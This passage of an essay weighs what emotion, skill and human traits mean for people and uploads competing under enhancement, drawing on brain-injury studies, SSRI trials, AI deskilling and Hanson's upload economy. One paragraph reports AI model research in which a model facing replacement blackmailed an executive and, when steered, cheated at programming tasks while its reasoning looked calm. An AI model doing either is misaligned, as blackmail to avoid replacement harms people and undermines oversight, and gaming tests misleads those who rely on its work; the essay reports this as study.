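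Bechara and colleagues replied that their hypothesis is about whether an emotional signal is present, and does not depend on whether players understand the game. If the signal were missing, they would expect a patient to know that a deck is bad and still take a card from it. They added that a person needs a "stop" signal to drop a habit, and that this signal is emotional. This is a fair defence, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because almost any failure to act on knowledge could then be attributed to a missing signal.

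Later studies of healthy players give the hypothesis only modest support. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019) pooled 15 of them in *Sweating the small stuff* and found a correlation of 0.22 between sweating before a choice and doing well, which would account for about 5 per cent of the differences in players' results. The difference in sweating between good and bad decks was even smaller, and they warn that studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished.

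The two sides disagree about why the patients failed, but they agree that a person can know which choice is better and still not make it. An edit to the engineer's emotions could therefore harm her decisions even if her knowledge and IQ were unchanged and she passed every test her doctor gave her.

### When caring less pays

Patients like these can also do better than healthy people. In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) gave each participant $20 and 20 chances to invest a dollar. If the participant invested, the experimenter tossed a coin. Heads lost the dollar, and tails paid $2.50. Investing a dollar therefore returned $1.25 on average, so the best plan was to invest every time. Participants later received a gift certificate for whatever they had left.

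| Group | Share of rounds invested | Share invested after a loss | Average final amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 patients with damage to emotion-related areas | 83.7% | 85.2% | $25.70 |
| 19 healthy people | 57.6% | 40.5% | $22.80 |
| 7 patients with damage elsewhere | 60.7% | 37.1% | $20.07 |

All three groups began by investing often. The healthy people and the patients with other injuries became more cautious as the game went on, especially after losing, though a lost toss has no effect on the next one. The patients with damage to emotion-related areas kept investing about as often as before.

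The earnings exaggerate the emotion-impaired patients' advantage. At the investment rates in the table, they could expect to finish with about $24.20 and the healthy people with about $22.90, a gap of $1.30. The other $1.60 of the actual $2.90 gap was luck with the coin. Luck also explains why the patients with other injuries earned the least even though they invested slightly more often than the healthy people. The investment rates are better evidence than the earnings, and the difference in those rates was large.

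The game also favored players who invested often, whatever their reason. If tails had paid only $1.50, each investment would have lost 25 cents on average. At the same investment rates, the emotion-impaired patients would have finished with about $15.80 on average and the healthy people with about $17.10. The patients might have noticed the worse terms and stopped investing, but there is little reason to expect this, since all 15 had done badly at the Iowa game, where continued risk-taking also led to losses.

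Players knew the odds in the investment game but had to discover them in the Iowa game. Shiv and colleagues suggest that emotion may get in the way when the odds are known and help when they are not, though they had not tested this. An insurer pricing thousands of similar policies knows the odds fairly well, but an engineer deciding whether to join a new company doesn't, and she can't make that decision 20 times and take the average. George Loewenstein, one of the researchers, told Discover in *Do Emotions Cloud Common Sense?* that in other situations this kind of risk-taking can lead people to lose their jobs and families.

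There is less evidence about people who feel very little fear. Shiv and colleagues retell Damasio's story of a patient who drove safely over a patch of ice where other drivers had braked in panic and skidded. He remembered not to brake, and no fear stopped him from acting on that. But this is a single anecdote about a man who already knew what to do. Three of the patients in the investment game had damage to both amygdalae, which are important for fear. They invested in 85 per cent of rounds, but two of them also had severe memory loss. The evidence about pain is clearer. People born without the ability to feel it often burn themselves or break bones without noticing, so removing pain completely would be a dangerous enhancement.

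### Turning feeling down in healthy people

An edit that people would pay for is likely to be milder than a brain injury. The closest existing equivalent may be an antidepressant. Many patients who take selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), a common type, report emotional blunting, a general dulling of their feelings.

In *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity* (2023), Langley, Armand and colleagues gave 32 healthy people an SSRI and 34 others a placebo for about 26 days. The volunteers then played learning games, including one in which the better of two options changed partway through. The people on the drug based their choices less on what had been rewarded before.

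Models of such games often describe a choice between two options with this formula for the chance of picking the better one:

**1 / (1 + e^(−βd))**

Here d is how much better the option seems from past results, and β is the person's reinforcement sensitivity, or how strongly that difference affects the choice. If d is 0.4 and β is 5, she picks the better option 88 per cent of the time. If β falls to 2.5, she picks it 73 per cent of the time, even though she has learned just as much. If β were zero, she would choose at random, like the person Damasio describes for whom all options seem equal.

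The real effect was too small to make the volunteers noticeably worse at the game, and they made no more errors by the standard measures. The drug also did not significantly change their memory, attention, moral judgements or recognition of emotions. In the questionnaires, the only significant difference was that volunteers taking the drug reported more difficulty reaching orgasm. Langley and colleagues suggest that lower sensitivity to reward may be what patients experience as blunting. This is plausible, but the experiment does not show that these healthy volunteers felt duller.

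*Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram* (Langley, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a second study from the same project, found a different result. Its 64 volunteers chose between pictures that won or lost money. Those on escitalopram seemed to learn more slowly from losses, though the evidence for this was weak by the researchers' own measure. Their sensitivity to reinforcement was unchanged, and they chose correctly just as often. Of the earlier studies the paper cites, one found that a week on an SSRI made people learn more from punishment and less from reward, and another found that two weeks improved learning from both.

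These drugs show how hard it could be to turn down only unwanted feelings, although they were not designed as enhancements and a better one might work more precisely. Someone who took a drug to worry less could also find success less rewarding and sex less enjoyable. If her work didn't suffer, she would have no competitive reason to stop.

### Emotion-like signals in language models

In people, it is hard to change the signal without changing the feeling, but researchers can directly change something like the signal in a language model, an AI system that learns to predict text. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling that emotion. They averaged the model's internal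 activity across those stories and subtracted the average for the other emotions. This gave them a pattern for each emotion, called an "emotion vector", which they could strengthen or weaken.

The patterns affected what the model chose. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Strengthening the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the chess scale, a 212-point gain would raise an activity's chance of being chosen over an equally rated one from 50 to about 77 per cent.

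The patterns also affected the model's conduct. In one test, an early version played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had found out about an executive's affair. It resorted to blackmail 22 per cent of the time. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that this rose to 72 per cent when researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern and weakened "calm", and fell to zero when they did the reverse. Weakening the "nervous" pattern also led to more blackmail, according to Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*. Something like anxiety had apparently been restraining the model. In a different test, strengthening "desperate" made the model cheat more at programming tasks, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm.

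*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) applies similar methods to three models other than Claude, all of which process images as well as text.

Goldenberg and Gross think these patterns do only part of what emotions do. Fear also narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and lasts until the danger has passed. They find no such effects in Claude, where the patterns influence what it writes much as any other part of the context would. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that a model can represent fear while attributing it to someone else, such as a fictional character. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude used the same patterns for its own role as for other speakers, and they do not claim that Claude feels anything.

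Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, examines whether such models have "functional valence", meaning states that function like pleasant or unpleasant feelings whether or not the model is conscious of them. He argues that current experiments can't properly distinguish these states from preferences, judgements about value or role-play. In one study he reviews, researchers showed models pairs of conversations and asked which had made them happier. Larger models answered more consistently, but a model could rank conversations consistently even if none had felt good or bad to it.

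The experiments show that a signal resembling emotion can influence choices in a system with no heart or sweat glands, but not whether it can do so without feeling. Even if the model feels nothing, it learned these patterns from text by people who had feelings. An upload that lost its feelings might keep the signals and still make sensible decisions, but someone who uploaded in the hope of enjoying her life would not get what she wanted.

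### Editing one emotion at a time

Removing all emotion would probably be a poor way to compete. Damasio's patients had normal IQs but lost money and status, and they couldn't plan a working day, which few employers would accept. Rivals would gain more by reducing only the emotions that interfere with a particular job. Brain-computer interfaces or better drugs might make this possible, though today's antidepressants are far less precise.

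Fear is an obvious emotion to remove. A trader who no longer felt afraid after each loss might earn more, provided that her firm's risk department knew the odds and limited her bets. But she would not have those limits outside work, where she might drive too fast or gamble with her savings. An employer who wanted fearless staff might also want to check how they felt, although the European Union bans most uses of AI to recognise emotions at work.

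Losing the capacity for boredom could help with a much wider range of work. Williams lists boredom and mental effort among the states that can feel good or bad, and both make people want to stop. Without them, the engineer could spend all day on repetitive checks and not mind. Her judgement might suffer, because boredom is sometimes a sign that a task is no longer worth doing. She could spend a month perfecting a feature that nobody uses. A manager could correct that by telling her what to work on, but nobody at the firm would have the same reason to notice that she no longer wanted to go to choir practice. This edit leads more directly than the others to the drudgery Bostrom describes.

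None of these experiments tested grief. Reducing it would save working time, and people whose grief has stopped them from living normally for years might need that treatment. For others, the main drawback might be losing something they value. If the engineer's father died and she was cheerful again by the evening, she might wonder whether she had loved him as much as she thought. Her friends might wonder how much they mattered to her. She could reasonably want to grieve less intensely, or to be able to work after a few weeks, without wanting to give up grief entirely.

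Anger and guilt matter for cooperation, and competition may have helped produce them. Goldenberg and Gross note that anger makes people more sensitive to broken norms and that guilt moves them to repair harm. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. A player who felt no anger might accept $1 out of $10, which is better than nothing if the two never meet again. But if others learned that she always accepted, they would keep offering her $1. Langley and colleagues included this game in their 2023 tests, and the drug did not significantly change the volunteers' results, so mild blunting may leave resistance to unfair offers intact.

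Temporary edits would be safer than permanent ones. A surgeon who reduced her fear for one operation could look back that evening, with her fear restored, and judge whether she had taken foolish risks. After a permanent edit, she would have to judge the result with her altered emotions. Fear also helps make people careful about editing their own minds, so someone who had permanently reduced it might agree more readily to the next edit.

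## What remains of a person who hands mental work to machines?

An engineer who lets an AI write her code might, after a few years, be unable to write it herself, even though she has not edited her brain and can close the program whenever she likes. Philosophers disagree about where a mind ends, and whether hers has become smaller or larger depends partly on the answer.

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argued that a mind can include things outside the body. One of their examples is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. This takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, compared with about a second to turn the shape in the imagination. Clark and Chalmers imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button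 does. They argue that the implant's work would clearly be part of her thinking, so it is arbitrary to leave out the button's work only because the button is outside her head.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a good memory, recalls the address and walks there too. Most people would say Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. If he had written 51st Street by mistake, he would have believed that instead, even if nothing inside his head were different.

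Four features of the notebook make this plausible:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it might be relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. He wrote each entry because he had consciously accepted it.

Clark and Chalmers are less sure that a belief needs the fourth feature, since people may pick up beliefs without noticing. They conclude that the notebook is part of Otto himself. If so, outsourcing has enlarged him, and interfering with a person's notebook could in some cases be as serious as interfering with the person.

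In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would usually fail these conditions because few people relied on it or trusted it enough. Clark has since become more optimistic about such technology. In an interview quoted by Downes (2025), he says that outside information counts if it is properly integrated with what the brain knows, and that people will soon routinely extend their minds with personalised AI.

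An AI that searches the engineer's own notes is much like Otto's notebook. An AI that composes a new answer is less like it, because she has never accepted that answer before. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto would believe something that another person had secretly written in his notebook. The question matters more for an AI service, because the company that runs it can change it overnight for millions of people at once.

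Otto's notebook works like a memory partly because he automatically accepts what it says. If the engineer accepted her AI's answers in the same way, she would no longer be judging them. The habit that could make the AI part of her mind would therefore also make her easy to mislead.

### Growing and shrinking at once

The opposite view is that a person's mind is what she could still use if she lost all her devices. Clark and Chalmers call this the "Naked Mind". They reply that brains are unreliable too, since people sleep and get drunk, and that what matters is whether a resource is generally available when needed. A defender of the Naked Mind could answer that a good night's sleep restores Inga's memory, whereas Otto may never get back a lost notebook.

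If the Naked Mind is what counts, each mental task handed to a machine can leave less of the person. Bostrom's uploads, which buy one mental module after another, would end up with almost nothing of their own, however capable the whole system became.

The two sides can agree on all the facts. Suppose the engineer could once do ten kinds of task alone. With an AI she can do thirty, but she has forgotten how to do six of the original ten on her own. A defender of the extended mind could say she has grown from ten to thirty, while a critic could say she has shrunk from ten to four. Both counts are correct, but what she can do with the AI matters more to an employer who supplies it, while what she can do alone matters more to her if she loses her job or the AI's price goes up tenfold.

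Clark told New Scientist that people who extend their minds through online services become vulnerable if those services fail. He also thinks offloading can lead to more offloading, because people who use their brains less may then need more help.

### Do people lose the skills they hand over?

The engineer's six forgotten tasks are a made-up example, and the skill that real people lose is hard to measure. Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors used it on some days and not on others, so researchers could measure how well they worked alone after getting used to the AI.

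*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes the results that Budzyń and colleagues published the same year. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found an adenoma or cancer in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the next three months, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without the AI. If the AI caused the whole fall, the doctors missed growths they would have found before in about one patient in seventeen.

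One possible cause is that the doctors had become used to looking around less. In an earlier experiment that Zhou mentions, viewers' eyes travelled a shorter distance when an AI was marking the colonoscopy videos.

The Polish researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for three months, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, and that the extra work might explain the fall. Zhou adds that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, suggests that the season or the mix of patients could also have contributed. But the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so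 the doctors should have found slightly more adenomas.

A Norwegian trial tested the same worry by giving doctors the AI and then taking it away. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. A polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma.

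| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after losing the AI than before getting it.

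The trial was too small to rule out a loss. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. By then the less experienced doctors had also had many more months of practice and might have been expected to improve. The AI may have done no harm, or it may have prevented some of that improvement. The two studies can both be right if the loss is small, or if it happens mainly when doctors are busy.

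The evidence on writing is even harder to interpret. In a 2025 experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues, which Zhou cites, people wrote essays of the kind used in the SAT, an American college admissions test, while researchers recorded electrical activity in their brains. Those who used ChatGPT showed the least brain engagement. The researchers call the result "cognitive debt", which suggests that the writers will be worse off later. But people who get a machine to write for them have less to do, so low brain activity during the task does not show that they would write worse on their own a month later.

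*The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* describes a randomised experiment in which students with ChatGPT's help wrote essays about as good as those of students with a human expert's help, but did much less to plan and check their own thinking, which the researchers called "metacognitive laziness". Other studies have found small to medium gains in students' higher-order thinking when the AI gave them feedback over several exchanges or offered options to compare. A student who asks AI to attack her argument may therefore think harder than she would have alone, but it will take her longer than asking for a finished essay, and she may get the same mark.

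### When does a person still add something?

Losing a skill barely hurts a person's ability to compete if a machine is always available and does the task better. An employer will then want to know whether the person improves on what the machine could do alone.

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. The engineer checks its work and overrules it 60 times, correcting 40 mistakes and spoiling 20 right answers, which raises the score to 920. Now suppose a better AI gets 990 right. Even if she catches all ten mistakes, the score falls to 980 if she still spoils 20 right answers. She has become a liability, although her judgement is as good as before. Her checking also takes time, which can hold up a machine that works faster than she does.

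Chess players have faced this problem for longer than most people. After the computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, some players began competing in teams with computers. A human member of such a team is useful only while she can see something the computer misses.

In colonoscopy the doctor has to steer the camera, so nobody can compare a doctor using AI with the AI alone. Zhou reports pooled results from 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients, compared with 36.7 per cent for doctors without it. But the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing measurable, and neither did doctors at Zhou's own hospital, which decided not to keep the AI.

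Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials like these may make AI look better than it is. Doctors who are used to the AI may do worse when it is switched off, which would widen the difference between the two groups even if the AI adds nothing new. Zhou thinks this is hard to establish without knowing which doctors in each trial had used AI before.

### A proof that outran its author

The human share of a task can also change during the work. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude.

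Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge began with a much simpler problem, where he saw a way to combine two very different ideas. He then guided Claude to a setting where the same combination might work on the real problem. Claude increasingly took the lead after that, and he thought one step it suggested would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". In his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His timeline of the main advances covers less than six weeks.

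By the end he had a complete proof that he had not yet mastered, and he admits he knows little about some of the mathematics it depends on. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, though a shorter version followed within days. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that two independently written checking programs found no errors. Mathematicians could therefore be sure that the hypothesis was true before any of them could explain why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

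People disagree about how much Alpöge mattered. Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that the proof needed extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician and that current AI could not have found it alone. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also suggests that this proof needed its human guide, unlike other recent AI results. Claude had previously proved a weaker result about the same problem with much less help. According to Scientific American, it tried 650 ideas that failed, while its human minders did little more than tell it to "keep going". Anthropic describes how Alpöge and a colleague examined that result afterwards to understand what was new in it.

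Alpöge's account is based on his memory of a single project, and he works for the company that sells Claude. But mathematicians usually want credit for their proofs, so he also had a reason to play down what Claude did. His account doesn't measure how much he and Claude each contributed, but it suggests that he contributed most at the start, when someone had to choose a direction, and least near the end.

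Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, writes that mathematicians are used to being "telescope and astronomer in one". AI separates these roles, so a mathematician can leave the search to a machine and concentrate on choosing where it searches and interpreting the results. The mathematician Terence Tao, also quoted by McBurnett, wants his profession to care less about who proves something first and more about explaining proofs and finding better ones. Many mathematicians might enjoy that work. But as long as jobs and prizes go to whoever is first, someone who stops to understand each step may lose them to someone who doesn't.

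### What has to stay with the person?

David Holmes, who helped write a declaration on AI in mathematics, told Quanta Magazine that authorship used to combine several roles. An author had the idea, wrote the text, took responsibility for mistakes and could answer questions about the work. An AI cannot fill all these roles, so mathematicians now have to decide which ones a human author must keep.

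Other mental tasks can be divided too. Four parts seem worth keeping for the person, even when a machine does everything else: forming the goal, judging the result, being able to refuse it, and having whatever experience made the task worth doing.

A person who lets an AI choose her goals may get a lot done, but not necessarily anything she wanted. But her goals don't have to be fixed before she starts. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* points out that an AI's answer may lead a student to see her problem differently, and a good teacher's question can do the same. A new goal can still be her own if she takes it up because she finds it better and could still say why.

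Judging a result takes some skill, so losing skills can matter even if the machine never breaks down. Someone who has forgotten arithmetic won't notice that a bill of £90 for three coffees must be wrong. But people don't always have to repeat work to judge it. Mathematicians trust the Riemann proof because programs that had no part in finding it have checked it, though there is no equivalent of a proof checker like Lean for most decisions at work or at home.

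Being able to refuse requires an alternative. The engineer can reject the AI's code only if she, or someone she can ask, could write something else in the time available. If her firm sets deadlines that nobody can meet without accepting the AI's first answer, she still has the right to refuse but can rarely use it.

Experience is the hardest part of mental life to hand to a machine. Clark and Chalmers accept that a person's experiences may depend only on what happens inside her, even if her beliefs depend partly on things outside her. If an AI wrote a song for her choir, she could enjoy singing it but would miss the pleasure of writing it.

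Handing arithmetic to a machine passes this test easily. A person who uses a calculator still decides what to work out, can check the answer with a rough estimate, and can go back to working on paper. Few people will miss long division, and those who enjoy it can still do it.

Most people remember addresses and phone numbers only to use them, so they can leave these to a machine. Memories that people like to relive are different. A 2018 study of museum visitors, described in New Scientist, suggests that people who photograph an object rely on their phones to remember it. A photograph may remind the engineer of a day at the beach with her father, but only if she paid enough attention at the time to remember some of it. She also needs some memories of her own to check the stored ones against. Otto has no such memory of the addresses in his notebook, so if someone changed one, he would walk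 to the wrong street.

What a person loses by letting an AI write for her depends on what the text is for. The engineer loses nothing if an AI applies for a parking permit on her behalf. But Clark and Chalmers mention a philosopher who thinks best by writing and develops her ideas as she goes. If an AI wrote her first draft, it would settle her position before she had worked it out, and she might accept the result because it sounded reasonable. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) examines cases like this, in which an AI takes part in forming what a person writes or draws, and warns of creative atrophy and alienation. The philosopher would do more of the thinking herself if she wrote the draft and the AI criticised it.

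People have most to lose when they hand over personal decisions. Erler and Müller describe one moral adviser that recommends what to do and another that questions a person, as Socrates did, so that she thinks more carefully and decides for herself. The questioning would give her more practice at judging and refusing, though a recommendation would be quicker.

Erler and Müller also warn that a company could design an adviser to steer users towards choices that suit the company. They suggest that advisers should always give detailed reasons, but this protects only users who can follow those reasons and are willing to reject them. If the engineer asked whether to take a treatment that ended her need for sleep, an adviser made by the firm that sold the treatment might give her very persuasive reasons to take it.

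A worker considering a treatment that would let her give up sleep could safely have an AI research what it costs, how often it causes harm and how many of her colleagues have taken it, as long as she could check the AI's sources. Only she can judge how much she would miss her dreams, or decide what she wants the extra hours for. A rival who let an AI make every decision would be quicker, and in routine work she could lose a promotion to that rival. But people make few decisions as important as giving up sleep, so she could spend a month on each and hardly fall behind.

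## Could human traits survive fierce competition?

Fierce competition produced human beings, who still make friends, tell jokes and fall in love. These traits might also survive competition between enhanced people and uploads. Engineers may not understand brains well enough to remove the traits, or people who keep them may do better than people who don't.

### Copying minds that nobody understands

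In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) imagines a world in which uploads, which he calls ems, do almost all the work. Engineers could make an em without knowing how a brain thinks. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he compares this to running old software on a new computer. A programmer can write an emulator that makes the new machine behave like the old one without learning how the software works.

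A programmer who doesn't understand a program can't safely rewrite it. Hanson therefore assumes that engineers could make only "a limited set of tweaks" to an upload's mind. An employer who wanted better workers would mostly have to choose better people to copy.

He expects most uploads to be copies of about 1,000 highly selected people, or one in eight million of those now alive. They would be as exceptional as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions, and they would love their jobs. Because anyone could copy a good worker, wages would fall to little more than the cost of running the computer. Uploads might work 12 hours a day, or 84 hours in a seven-day week, which is less than the 90 hours the engineer already works.

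These workers would still have lovers and friends. Whole teams of copies would start work, socialise and retire together. Hanson thinks uploads would tend to be married and religious, because he believes such people are more productive. He also thinks they would bring back rituals that rich countries have dropped, perhaps with more group singing. He doubts they would completely lose any major human capacity, and thinks they would be more likely to lose some of their inclination towards art, sex or parenting. He expects the features that last longest to include those that support social life and those that people share with most mammals.

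An upload would probably still need sleep, because engineers would have copied that need along with the rest of the brain. But employers could avoid paying for much of it. Scott Alexander's review of the book (*Book Review*, Slate Star Codex, 2016) describes a surgeon who gets one good night's sleep before the hospital saves a copy of her. When the working version tires, the hospital lets her finish the operation, deletes her and starts again from the saved copy, so one night's sleep could be enough for thousands of shifts.

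Employers could treat leisure in the same way. In another of Alexander's examples, one upload is always on holiday. Every morning a company makes 1,000 copies of her, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Each copy remembers a life of constant holidays and starts work in a good mood, but leisure makes up only about 0.1 per cent of all the time these uploads experience. Hanson expects short-lived copies to do most of the work, although the copies in his book usually have shorter tasks. He estimates that they would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever they learned on the job would be lost when they ended. He also thinks most uploads would see the end of such a copy as a part of life they won't remember, not as a death.

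So the limit on editing protects the capacity for leisure much better than it protects leisure itself. It does not fully protect inclinations either, because people already differ. Some want no romance or prefer to be alone, and an employer could copy these people without editing anything.

### Would employers copy the most robot-like people?

Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan raised a similar objection on Econlib. He asked why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" people, whom he described as "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". If they did, Hanson's predictions about love and religion would describe people whom nobody wanted to copy. In another Econlib post (2016), Caplan compared uploads to farm animals, which their owners breed for docility. In *Robin's Turing Test*, on Bet On It, he argues that docile slaves are more profitable because owners don't have to spend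 anything on frightening them into obedience.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and we easily recognise them as human. He adds that threats of pain seem to work only for the most routine physical labour. Employers usually find other ways to motivate workers who need to be creative, take the initiative or persuade others.

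Hanson then looked for evidence on docility itself. Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery* reports that personality researchers treat docility as part of passivity, which correlates most strongly with neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel distress. Neurotic people are less productive in most jobs, but passive people also tend to be more agreeable, which helps. Hanson found no data on what slave owners would pay for docility, but he found that buyers in the American South valued a guarantee that a slave would not run away, which seems close to what Caplan had in mind.

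Caplan checked five random pages of the book and judged 80 per cent of it wrong. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson counted the errors Caplan listed and got 63 per cent. By his count, about half of those were errors only if uploads would be like robots.

Caplan suggests that an owner could make a few dozen copies of someone to find out how much she can achieve. An employer could test docile and independent people in the same way and keep whichever did the job better. Docile people might well be better at checking invoices, but they would be less likely to be better at designing a product, where a worker who never disagrees can let a bad plan go ahead. Hanson's more sociable uploads would then survive in some jobs and not in others, and their number would depend on how much of the work was routine.

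### Once minds can be edited

Alexander doubts that the tweaks would stay limited. Hanson allows that uploads might suppress their sexuality, perhaps with a switch they could control. Alexander replies that a high enough dose of an existing antidepressant can already do this, and expects uploads to do it almost immediately. He suggests that employers could also apply the effects of a stimulant permanently, and only to the parts of the brain where it helps, and could control the worker's reward centre, the system that makes things feel good. A worker with both edits might never want to think about anything except her task. He sees "almost no interesting difference" between a world of such workers and the economy he had imagined with no people in it.

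In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson responds that Alexander underrates how useful ordinary human habits are. A wandering mind can notice a problem that a focused one misses. Workers who do only their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, which love and sex can help maintain. Since these habits once helped people compete, Hanson expects engineers to repair and reuse most of them. His example is Alexander himself, who works full time as a psychiatrist, still writes long essays, and would probably not get much more done on drugs that kept him focused. The knapsack trial supports this a little, because the stimulants made people try harder without improving their results.

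Breaks are useful too. According to figures Alexander quotes from the book, mental performance falls by about 0.1 per cent for each minute of work and recovers by about 1 per cent for each minute of rest. A worker therefore needs about one minute of rest for every ten she works, or a little over an hour in a 12-hour day.

The figures also show that this argument protects very little. An employer has a reason to give the engineer an hour of breaks, but no reason to give her a free evening beyond what she needs to recover. A habit that was useful in the past may also no longer be useful. Inclinations can outlast the conditions that favoured them, as in Bostrom's example of people who have few children although they could support many.

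Uploading would also make brains much easier to study. Alexander points out that researchers could test an edit on thousands of copies of the same mind and reload any that went wrong. They could also profit from edits that worked. A reader of Hanson's blog imagines an edited upload that does the same work with 10 per cent less computing power. Copies of it could take over a whole industry, and the researchers could charge 5 per cent of the copies' wages until someone made a better upload.

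Even small tweaks could add up. Hanson assumes about 1,000 useful ones will exist by the time wages have fallen. If each raised output by 0.1 per cent, and the gains multiplied, an upload with all of them would produce 2.7 times as much as one with none.

Hanson also assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when uploads arrived. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016) described a related assumption, that human-level intelligence is hard to understand, as one of the most doubtful in the book. Events so far have gone against Hanson, since AI has already helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and nobody has uploaded a fly. If AI gets good at neuroscience before anyone uploads a person, engineers may be able to edit even the first uploads extensively.

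In *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, Hanson considers what happens when minds like ours have to compete with other software on the same computers. He thinks the human-like minds would have one real advantage because languages, firms and laws already suit them, but he expects their descendants to change a lot. One reader suggests the changes might depend on the job. A help-line worker would lose the ability to take offence, so that callers could swear at it all day, and a programmer would lose sexual desire and the wish for personal glory.

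Hanson mainly argues that the loss of human traits would be delayed, and he doesn't promise that they would last. The period he describes would take only a year or two by the calendar, though it would seem like thousands of years to fast uploads. In the book's *Introduction*, he calls the present a "dreamtime", in which wealth lets people behave in ways that selection would normally eliminate. Unless governments strongly regulate reproduction, he expects later generations to behave in almost whatever way best perpetuates that behaviour, so human traits would have to stay useful to last.

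### Friendship as a winning strategy

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a December 2025 keynote that many human traits would survive fierce competition. He was discussing a future with trillions of competing AIs, but much of his argument applies to enhanced people too.

He begins with plankton, which compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. There are still a huge number of species rather than a single best type. One reason is that getting better at one thing brings smaller and smaller gains. Another is that an organism can't use the same energy for both growth and defence. Each successful species also creates openings for others, such as those that eat it. As a type becomes more common, its rivals gain more by adapting to counter it, and its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

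Similarly, if nearly everyone at the engineer's firm worked tirelessly and never asked questions, the firm might gain more from one person who doubted the plan than from another tireless worker. But variety alone isn't worth much. As Millidge says, plankton presumably have no values, and a world with a million kinds of unfeeling worker would still be what Bostrom called uninhabited.

The more important part of the talk is about where human values came from. Alexander had argued in *Meditations on Moloch* that these values flourish when competition eases. Millidge thinks the opposite is nearer the truth, because creatures freed from competition tend to drift in random directions, few of which lead to anything valuable. In his view, people and many other animals feel affection because those with friends get help when they are in trouble. Play and curiosity lead them to try new things and learn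 from the results. Anger makes them punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Cultures then turn these drives into ideas such as honour, charity and justice, and teach them to each generation.

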